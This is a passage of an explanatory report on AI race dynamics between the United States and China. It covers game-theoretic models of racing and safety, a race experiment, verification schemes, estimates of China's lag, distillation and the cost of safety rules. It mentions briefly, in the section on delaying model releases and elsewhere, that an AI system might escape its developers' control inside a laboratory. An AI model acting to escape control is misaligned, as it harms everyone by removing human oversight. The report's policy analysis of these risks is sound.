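But sabotage may be less reliable than nuclear deterrence. A government would have to notice in time that a rival was close, and a breakthrough in software is harder to see than a missile silo. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders might dismiss the danger as science fiction, that cyberattacks might fail, and that few governments would bomb a nuclear power to stop apparently harmless research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that if AI projects became very resistant to sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

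Aschenbrenner also expects countries to be strongly tempted to strike first. He proposes that democracies build a lead of about two years, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if it accepts safety rules. China would have to trust a promise that the United States could soon break without fear of punishment. *Demonstrating Restraint* calls the fear that the leader would destroy other countries "trampling". A government with that fear might attack before any offer arrived.

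### Is a rival's victory worse than losing control?

The last premise of the rivalry argument is that a rival's lead would be worse than the danger of haste. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, has said almost exactly this about military AI. Arbel and Tokson quote him as saying that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An imperfectly aligned AI has goals that differ from those of the people using it.

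The premise compares how likely each outcome is as well as how bad it is. Haste is worthwhile if

fall in the chance of rival dominance × harm of that dominance > rise in the chance of losing control × harm of losing control

Suppose slowing down would make China 40 percentage points more likely to reach superintelligence first. If arriving first leads to dominance one time in eight, as in the illustration with 50% chances, slowing down adds 5 points to the chance of Chinese dominance. An American who considers Chinese dominance half as bad as losing control of AI should accept the faster pace only if it adds less than 2.5 points to the risk of losing control. If the first to arrive always dominated, the limit would be 20 points. The calculation leaves out smaller losses, such as slower growth or dependence on foreign software, but a country could recover from those, and it would be hard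 to justify a serious risk of extinction to avoid them.

People can reasonably disagree about how tyranny compares with extinction. Those who expect AI to make tyranny permanent may think it nearly as bad, but people living under a dictatorship are still alive and might one day free themselves. Aschenbrenner admits that China's leaders might behave responsibly with superintelligence, though he would not count on it.

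Very fast self-improvement makes the first state more likely to dominate the others, but it also leaves people less time to notice and correct a dangerous system. Amadori and colleagues find that people who fear a rival's dominance and people who fear extinction largely agree about how powerful AI will become, and disagree mainly about whether its owners will be able to control it.

Aschenbrenner's best reply is that a lead makes safety easier. A country two years ahead, rather than two months, could spend six months on safety work and still be in front. If China would otherwise build superintelligence first, and with less care, racing might even lower the total risk of losing control. But this helps only if the leader pauses to do the safety work. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would, since the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share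 human goals.

Loss of control would also harm the winner, its rival and every country that never took part. Bessent seems to accept that both powers share this danger. In November 2026 he described a dialogue with China on superintelligence that would cover the testing of advanced models, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). If each government separately accepted a 10% risk of losing control to avoid coming second, the chance that at least one of them would do so is

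1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast such gambles with a decision made before the first atomic test in 1945, when some scientists feared the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times as high.

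## Why would a race make developers less careful?

Two governments can both fear losing control of AI and still take chances with it, because a government that hurries keeps most of the advantage while everyone shares the danger. A simple game with invented numbers shows how strong the temptation to hurry can be.

### A game with two states

Suppose two states are building superintelligence, and each chooses to be careful or fast. The winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that is fast alone wins 90% of the time. Each fast state also adds h to the chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. On average, a state gets:

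| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 50 | 10 × (1 − h) |
| Fast | 90 × (1 − h) | 50 × (1 − 2h) |

Against a careful rival, a state does better by being fast if

90 × (1 − h) > 50, which means h < 40/90, or about 44%

Against a fast rival, it does better by being fast if

50 × (1 − 2h) > 10 × (1 − h), which again means h < 40/90

So when h is below 44%, each state does better by being fast, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if both had been careful. If h is 20%, two fast states get 30 each and run a 40% risk of disaster, while two careful states get 50 each and run no risk. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who both confess even though both would serve less time if they kept quiet.

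The label "prisoner's dilemma" fits only if people think haste is fairly safe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, disputes the label and lets readers enter their own estimate of the chance of doom. In the game above, a government that puts h at 50% should be careful even if its rival is not.

The value of second place matters too. Suppose the loser gets 40. Two careful states now get 70 each on average, and a lone fast state gets 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94 if there is no disaster. Being fast is better only if

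94 × (1 − h) > 70, which means h < 24/94, or about 26%

The threshold is the same against a fast rival. If h is 30%, two governments that believe the winner takes everything will both race, with a 60% chance of disaster. If they instead expect second place to be worth 40, both will be careful, although the technology is just as dangerous. Politicians who insist that second place is worthless therefore make a race more likely, even if they are wrong.

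The game also treats disaster as no worse than losing. If disaster is worse than losing by the same amount that losing is worse than winning, the first threshold falls from 44% to 21%.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

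A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If second place is worth 40 out of 100 to the team, e is 0.6.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε ÷ μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But with n teams, this one would have won with probability 1/n anyway, and in that case it has made a disaster more likely by ε. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

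s × e ÷ μ = 1 ÷ n, so s = μ ÷ (e × n)

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. If μ and e are both 1 and there are two teams, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the most capable team always wins, but its lead limits how careful it can be. Suppose it leads by Δ and chooses a safety level of s. The runner-up could overtake it by lowering its own safety level to just under s − Δ, which would be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up. Letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. The runner-up therefore gives up only if s is no higher than Δ ÷ e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the highest safety level the leader can choose and still win is 0.3,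 which leaves a 70% chance of disaster.

The next table shows the chance of disaster when capability matters more (μ = 2), calculated with the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| | Teams know nothing | Each team knows its own capability | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

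More teams and greater enmity between them usually make disaster more likely. More surprisingly, so can information about the teams' capabilities. A team that knows nothing about them behaves as if it were average, but a team that knows it is weak takes desperate risks, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts corners on safety to stay ahead.

Enmity depends partly on how the winner treats the losers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adapts the model to companies that promise in advance to share extraordinary profits. In the two-state game, if the winner had to give the loser 20 of its 100, the threshold for racing would fall from 44% to 32%. But the promise has to be believable, and a state with a decisive strategic advantage could break it.

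### When developers can watch and respond

After releasing a model, developers see what their rivals do and choose again how careful to be. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two companies that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. In the model, there is no danger until one company gets ahead of safety research, after which a disaster could end both companies' profits at any moment.

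Suppose that a company developing at full speed raises its own profit by 40% a year and lowers its rival's by 20%, and that safety research advances at half of full speed. The companies can race, or they can pace themselves to stay level with safety research. If both race, each one's profit grows faster by

(1 − 0.5) × (40% − 20%) = 10 points a year

If the leader paces itself while its rival races, the leader gives up

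(1 − 0.5) × 40% = 20 points a year

The companies' choices depend on how these numbers compare with the risk of disaster. If racing carries a risk below 10% a year, both companies consider the extra profit worth the danger, so neither wants to slow down. If the risk is above 20%, the leader should slow down even if its rival doesn't. Between 10% and 20%, each company does what it expects the other to do, so they could both slow down or both race.

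Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If it advanced at three quarters of full speed, the two limits would fall to 5% and 10%, because companies would give up less by waiting for it. The limits would also fall if companies counted the harm a disaster would do to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so a cheater can build up a lead before its rival notices. The formula in the model implies that the less dangerous companies think racing is, the sooner they have to detect cheating for pacing to last. For example, if they discount future profits by 30% a year and think racing carries a yearly risk of 15%, pacing can last if hidden progress comes to light within about three years. If they put the risk at 11%, it has to come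 to light within about six months.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, examines why companies with that view might still fail to pause. In its model, a company that stops cannot start again, and when the danger is high, each company wants to stop only if its rival stops as well. Both stop in time if each sees immediately when the other stops, but if they find out after a delay, both may keep going until disaster strikes.

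If the companies also suspect that their rival will never stop, and they have very little trust, they always race until disaster. With moderate trust, better monitoring can at first make things worse, because a company that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Monitoring helps again once it is fast enough. A pause that companies could reverse would be less risky than stopping for good, so a short pause probably needs less trust than these results suggest.

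### More competitors, less care

The race between companies within the United States may matter as much as the contest with China. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, spreading the same total resources over more companies makes the industry spend more on speed and less on safety. If there are enough companies, they race even though each expects to lose more than it gains from building artificial general intelligence.

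That sounds irrational, but a company cannot escape a disaster by staying out of the race. Suppose a disaster costs every company 100, and the chance that three racing companies cause one is 60%. A fourth company that stays out can expect to lose 60. If it joins, the chance of disaster rises to 65%, but if there is no disaster, it has a one-in-four chance of a prize worth 100. It can then expect

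0.35 × 25 − 0.65 × 100 ≈ −56

Joining the race is slightly better for the company and worse for everyone else. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that such companies "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." This could also explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation but keep building it. A rule that binds every company removes the pressure on them to sacrifice safety.

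Gan tried to put numbers on that pressure. His model of the months before AI surpasses the best human scientists has three companies competing for a commercial prize. A company that arrives a year before a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by 2.5. Each company accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least

3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825

on a scale where 1.39 corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe. The first term is the company's impatience, multiplied by three because it counts only a third of the danger it creates. The other, ten times as large, is the advantage a month's head start gives it over two rivals in a contest for half the industry's value. If all three followed a common rule, no company could gain a head start, and a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough.

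| | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies, no prize for speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

These figures assume that companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety research. If all of them spent 25%, the chance of catastrophe under a common rule would fall to 4.1%. In a race it would fall only to 54%, because companies would respond to the lower danger by going faster.

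One company's restraint also achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three slows to the pace that a common rule would set, the other two use 35% of their computing power to make AI more capable, down from 50%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful that a company could slow its rivals by convincingly committing to caution.

The 75% danger is an assumption. Gan also chose the strength of the competition so that three companies would race at the speed he had assumed, so his results do not show that real companies race this hard. If the danger of racing is 25% instead, a common rule lowers it to about 4%, and competition for the prize accounts for less than half of the difference rather than about two thirds.

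### What people did in a race experiment

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races, but experts worry about them. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI. The experts placed competition between developers or states among the five most severe. On average, they gave it a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so this is not an estimate of the chance of extinction.

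For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online, asked them to act as rival technology companies and analysed the choices of 338 participants. In each round, a player could choose safe development and advance one step, or unsafe development and advance one and a half. Unsafe development also paid more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had advanced furthest won 100 points, worth £2.

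A winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The chance of this was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen it, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 90% group, two players who always chose safe development would expect about 59 points each in a race of average length, and two who never did would expect about 7 each.

People in the 90% group chose unsafe development 56% of the time, the same as in the 60% group, compared with 64% in the 10% group. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general willingness to take risks would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

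People seemed to copy each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just made one. Someone who would otherwise choose unsafe development half the time would then choose it about 70% of the time.

The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. This result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the analysis left out what players had done in the first round. After a player's own unsafe choice, the effect of falling behind vanished or slightly reversed.

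The two researchers looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed. The analysis they had originally planned allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the tendency to copy was about half as strong and fell just short of statistical significance.

The experiment also lacked the most important feature of an AI race, which is that one side's disaster harms the other. The stakes were a few pounds, and no player had advisers, voters or months to think. The experiment is modest evidence that people hurry when their rivals do, and a reason not to assume that competitors will slow down simply because the danger is high.

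### The security dilemma

A race can also start between states that don't want to dominate anyone. In a security dilemma, a state takes steps to protect itself, a rival feels threatened and responds, and both end up less safe. John Herz named the problem in 1950. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that it is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds security holes for engineers to repair can also find them for an attacker.

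Suppose each state values mutual restraint at 80, racing alone at 70, a race between both at 30 and being the only one to hold back at 10. Unlike the states in the first game, these two would rather hold back together than win. But if a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it should hold back only if

80p + 10 × (1 − p) > 70p + 30 × (1 − p), which means p > 2/3

A government that is 60% sure of its rival's restraint will therefore race, although it would prefer not to. Its rival then has good reason to race as well.

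It is unusually hard to be sure who is ahead in AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments might both believe they are ahead, or both fear they are about to fall behind. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project, to build artificial general intelligence first. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so such a programme could provoke a race.

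This advice works only if the rival is frightened. If a government is determined to dominate, restraint will not reassure it and may give it time to catch up. A frightened state and an ambitious one can look the same from the outside, since both build data centres and say they are only defending themselves.

### What could change the game?

Verification helps most when states would hold back if they could be sure their rivals would too. *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes that the United States and China begin by telling each other where their major data centres are and how capable their unreleased systems have become. In the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, this kind of information makes disaster more likely. The teams in that model choose once and cannot respond to what they later see. States that can respond may use the same information to detect cheating, so sharing it is safer as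 part of an agreement. Without one, two states that discover they are nearly level may both take more risks.

Verification also has to be fast enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) considers a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Their agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. If a cheater needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead and its rival needs six months to respond, inspectors have six months to discover the cheating. If more computing power shortens the cheater's 12 months to seven, inspectors have only one month. Closer monitoring costs more, and the countries may eventually decide it is no longer worth paying for.

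Detecting violations is also not enough to deter them, because a state that expects no punishment has little reason to fear being caught. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an analysis suggesting that inspectors could detect a hidden facility with the power of 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. But the paper leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement at home and what they would do about a violation.

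Agreement about the danger can help even without a treaty. In the first game, if one government puts h at 10% and the other at 50%, the optimist races and the pessimist is careful. The pessimist still faces the actual danger and will probably lose the race. It can improve its position by giving its rival convincing evidence of the danger, since neither state would race if both put h above 44%. Such evidence gives a state a reason to slow down, whereas information about a rival's capabilities may make it more reckless.

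States may also cooperate because they expect to meet again. Suppose they repeat the first game with h at 20%, and each stays careful until the other is fast, after which both stay fast. A disaster ends the series. If there is always a 50% chance of another round, staying careful is worth 50 ÷ 0.5 = 100. A state that cheats gets 72 at once, but the race that follows adds only about 17, for a total of 89. If the chance of another round is just 20%, staying careful is worth about 63 and cheating about 77.

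Believing in a decisive strategic advantage therefore does harm by making winning look more valuable and by making the current round look like the last, so that nobody fears retaliation later.

### Where the models fit states badly

Most of these models describe companies, and a government can impose a common rule on all the companies in its country. No authority can do that to two great powers. States can also threaten sabotage or war, which the race models leave out.

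A state can also contain several competitors. If China stopped tomorrow, the American companies would still be competing with one another. A government could merge them, and Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find that consolidation can sometimes make a race safer. But a single national project would concentrate power, and a rival might see it as preparation for war.

The models also do not fully capture what leaders want. A company in these models loses only its profits in a disaster, whereas a government would lose its citizens, which should make it more cautious. But Armstrong and colleagues deliberately left out teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory, and some leaders in history have chosen ruin over surrender.

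Finally, in most of the models, being careful slows a developer down. It often does, since months of testing delay a release. But an army has little use for a weapon that ignores orders, and a company whose agents attack the wrong computers will lose customers, so developers have selfish reasons to prevent these failures even in a race. Competition is most likely to make developers skip precautions against dangers that would appear only after a system had become powerful, because until then a careless developer's product may work as well as a careful one's.

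## Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

The United States could probably slow AI development for several months and stay ahead of China, but a two-year delay would risk losing its lead. How long it could safely slow down depends on the size of that lead and on how much of China's progress comes from learning from American models.

### Are both countries racing for the same thing?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies the risks of AI, calls the story of a race towards decisive strategic advantage a "dangerous fiction". He argues that Americans have misread China's aims, and that acting on this mistake could start the race they imagine. But Amadori and colleagues quote him calling it plausible that AI could one day give its owner a lasting global advantage.

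Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces how American companies promoted the story of a race with China. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate after a privacy scandal at Facebook, warned that restricting facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a Californian bill requiring safety tests of powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's suggestions for the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including in its case for looser copyright rules.

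Senior officials under President Biden had nothing to sell, but after ChatGPT appeared they too came to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would keep the advantage. Transformer discloses that its own main funder, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had supported some of the research groups that influenced these officials. A company can also profit from a true claim, so this history is only a reason to check the claim.

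China's official plans partly support Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI Plus programme, which is mostly about growth and an ageing population, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The government's five-year plan of March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". A state project to build superintelligence would have to pool the country's computing power, and the government has made no concerted effort to do so. Even DeepSeek, the Chinese laboratory best known abroad, took its direction from America. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a source who said that without ChatGPT, DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars.

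Chinese companies are more ambitious than these plans suggest. Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI the company's primary objective. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Z.ai (Zhipu) co-founder Jie Tang said in June 2026 that China would match Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with alarming hacking skills, before the end of the year. The Beijing company Moonshot has released a major model every six months since July 2025. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that advises Congress on China, also describes sustained government support. Just Security reports that American intelligence agencies concluded in 2025 that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030.

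The Chinese government does not seem to be running a crash programme to build superintelligence, but several Chinese companies are trying to catch up with the leading American ones. If the American companies slowed down, the Chinese companies could overtake them without any state plan, provided they had enough chips and good ideas.

### How far behind is China?

Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and measures how much earlier an American model first reached the score of the best Chinese one. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro had passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April, according to a reply to Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*. The gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14 months.

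The gap looks much smaller in percentages. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Abiri cites the previous year's edition, in which the American lead on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 in a year. But a test has a maximum score, so if the leader improves from 80% to 98% and the follower from 62% to 97%, the gap shrinks from 18 points to one, even if the follower is still seven months behind at harder work. Months are a better measure for deciding how long a country can safely wait.

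Estimates differ on whether the gap is narrowing, though. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap might widen to nine months.

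These estimates compare released models. American companies often use their best models internally for months before releasing them, whereas Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. A December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

The same analysis relies on an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, which starts from chips. Leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have grown with computing power in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. The Institute estimates that distillation (training on the outputs of American models) wins back about 6.5 of those months. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.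 A simple formula fits both figures:

lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(American computing power ÷ Chinese computing power)

Each doubling of the American chip advantage adds 3.25 months to the lead. A sixteenfold advantage is four doublings, which gives a lead of 13 months. If distillation works like a fourfold increase in Chinese chips, the advantage falls to fourfold, or two doublings, and the lead falls to 6.5 months.

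The result is sensitive to the ratio. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) puts it at about nine, while the AI Futures Project has used five. At five, the formula gives a lead of 7.5 months without any distillation. That is close to the gap that Epoch AI observes, so distillation would explain almost none of the gap. The estimates cover different dates and include different chips. The Institute's estimate is the most relevant because it compares the leading laboratories, but the Institute's conclusion about distillation depends on the accuracy of that one estimate.

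There is little direct evidence about distillation. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho guesses that it cuts the computing power needed severalfold, though probably less than tenfold. In one comparison, the reduction was severalfold on a science test and more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test, so the saving depends heavily on what the developer wants the model to do. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, looks at what Anthropic had caught Chinese companies doing with Claude and judges the likely effect "very mixed". Saif Khan told the Hindustan Times, in *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, that the gap could almost double without distillation, but he has written for the Institute for Progress, so his figure is not independent confirmation.

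### Why a follower may slow down too

American developers now spend more than half of their computing power on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model attempts a problem repeatedly until it finds something that works. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on a stronger model's answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples written by its strongest one, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

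Followers also save money in other ways. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to escape the wind. American laboratories pay high prices for new training data and practice tasks, which suppliers sell to more buyers for far less some months later. Knowing that something is possible helps too. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although its developers had published little about how it worked.

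If the leader slowed down, its rivals would have fewer new answers to copy and fewer proven methods to imitate. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, seems to accept this. He forbade his AI laboratory to distil other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites a Chinese report that he said a company copying Claude could at best keep closing the gap and would find it difficult to overtake.

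Chinese laboratories also make their own discoveries, and would continue to do so. DeepSeek's methods for saving computing power are used around the world. In July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top a widely watched coding leaderboard, a result the company credits to changes in the model's design. But Ho sees no reason why laboratories with few chips should innovate faster than those with many, since testing an idea takes computing power. OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of it, developed modern language models, the scaling laws that guide their training, and reasoning models.

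A large supply of researchers also does little to change this. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites a study of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025.

Theft is a greater weakness in the argument. CNAS (2026), a think tank, lists industrial espionage, distillation and access to chips as China's three ways to make up for its shortage of computing power. Spies can steal a model before it is released. A slowdown would therefore be much safer if laboratories guarded their models well, and both the threat of Chinese spying and the concerns of American safety researchers currently give them reason to do so.

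American companies are also making distillation harder. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If the defences hold, the American lead should grow towards 13 months. But China would then depend less on new American models, so it would slow down less if America did. Supporters of a slowdown therefore can't fully count on both a bigger lead and China slowing down too.

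### Two ways to slow down

ChinaTalk examines two policies. Under the first, the government limits what companies can put into research, for instance by capping computing power or restricting the use of AI to automate AI research. Under the second, companies develop models as fast as before but test each one for longer before releasing it.

Limits on research would reduce the American lead. If American laboratories halved the computing power they use to develop models, the ratio would fall from 16 to eight. The lead would shrink from 13 months to just under ten without distillation, and from 6.5 months to about three with it. If they cut that computing power by three quarters, the lead with distillation would disappear. ChinaTalk likewise concludes that the United States would lose a good part of its lead under such limits, but probably not all of it.

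How long the limits last matters as much as how strict they are. Suppose they cut American progress to half its present speed while China carries on as before. A lead of 6.5 months would then last

6.5 ÷ 0.5 = 13 months

If Chinese laboratories could not keep up their speed without new American models, the United States might be able to use the full 13 months, and its lead would last 26 months. A complete halt would use up the lead twice as fast in either case.

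Dario Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. A one-year slowdown would fit within the lead if the relevant figure is 13 months, but not if it is 6.5. Two years would be too long on either figure, unless China also slowed down or the lead grew. Amodei accepts that the lead limits how long a slowdown can last, so he wants democracies to make it as large as possible.

Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its stock of chips, which amounts to a lead of several years, and that worrying about the lead in models is a mistake. The chips would survive a pause, so if Chinese models caught up, American companies could still run many more copies of their own and speed up research again. This is a good answer to the fear of gradual decline, but a weaker answer to the fear that a rival with slightly better AI could win permanently before the United States recovered.

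Restricting automated research has a drawback that the formula leaves out. The United States has more chips than China and can run more AI researchers, so automation should widen its lead. Restrictions would give up some of that gain, but they would limit the kind of progress that people find hardest to control.

Delaying the release of finished models has a very different effect. Suppose a Chinese laboratory can match an American model 6.5 months after its release by learning from the released model, or 13 months after its completion without that help, whichever comes first. The table shows the effect of longer delays.

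| American companies hold a model for | China matches it after its completion | China matches it after its release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 6.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 3 months | 9.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 6 months | 12.5 months | 6.5 months |
| 9 months | 13 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 13 months | 1 month |

A hold of up to six months does not reduce the public lead, and the true lead almost doubles. A longer hold shrinks the public lead, and if it lasts more than 13 months, the Chinese model comes out first. ChinaTalk reaches the same conclusion about a six-month hold. American companies would lose some revenue, but ChinaTalk does not expect all of the lost sales to go to Chinese competitors.

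A hold is also a weaker safety measure. It gives testers time to check whether criminals could misuse a model, but capabilities keep growing inside the laboratory, and a system might escape control there before it is released.

### What ordinary safety rules cost

Most of the safety laws that American politicians were debating in 2025 would slow developers far less than either of these policies. Scott Alexander estimates the cost of such laws in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, looking at bills such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These require companies to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties, and report the results.

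Two non-profits that run similar tests, METR and Apollo Research, had yearly budgets of roughly $5 million and $15 million. Alexander assumes a large company would spend $25 million. He expected OpenAI to spend $25 billion or more on training GPT-6, so the tests would add at most 0.1% to the cost. People who work in AI laboratories told him that paperwork, staffing and delay would bring the total nearer to 1%. He adds another 1% for measures that campaigners might ask for next, such as outside audits. If the United States could otherwise train a model ten times as large as China's, the extra 2% would reduce that to 9.8 times, which shortens the lead by about three days under the formula above.

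Alexander worries more about laws that apply to everyone who uses AI. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which would require schools, hospitals and businesses to assess every year whether their AI discriminates. Such a law might discourage small organisations from using AI at all, and he expects China to compete best at putting AI to use.

Abiri also thinks safety rules would do little harm, but for nearly the opposite reason. Alexander believes the American lead is large enough to withstand them. Abiri believes leads in AI vanish within months whatever governments do, so nobody should give up safeguards to get one. As evidence, he cites the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3, which fell from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 two years later. Rules would do the most harm if a lead were both valuable and easily lost, which neither of them considers likely.

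He adds that clear rules can help companies know what they are liable for, and cites a review which found that environmental regulation generally has little effect on competitiveness. This is only modest evidence about AI, because AI companies compete over months, while a carmaker can take years to adapt to a new emissions standard.

### Do small delays add up?

David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China, "so really, every month counts". On this view a rule that costs three days is still three days too many, and there will be others. Alexander takes the objection seriously enough to imagine that he is wrong by a factor of ten, and that ten such burdens pile up. If each raises the cost of training by 10%, the total cost rises by a factor of

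1.1^10 ≈ 2.6

which by the formula is worth about four and a half months, more than two thirds of a 6.5-month lead. None of the bills he discusses comes close to this. But it shows how a government could approve a series of rules, each of them reasonable, and give away most of its lead without ever deciding to.

Delay can slow progress as well as cost money, depending on when it happens. A company that has to wait three months for permission to begin training loses three months of progress, but if it waits three months to release a finished model, its engineers can meanwhile work on the next one. Regulators who want to protect the lead should therefore prefer tests at the end of development to permits at the beginning, although a permit may be the only way to stop a dangerous system from being built.

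Supporters of speed also fear that a country that loses its lead will never get it back. In a pitch document quoted by Amadori and colleagues, Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. So far this has not happened. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* notes that the most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025, and Chinese labs have stayed within about half a year of the frontier. The prediction could still come true if AI starts to speed up its own development, so a lead may be worth much more later than it is now.

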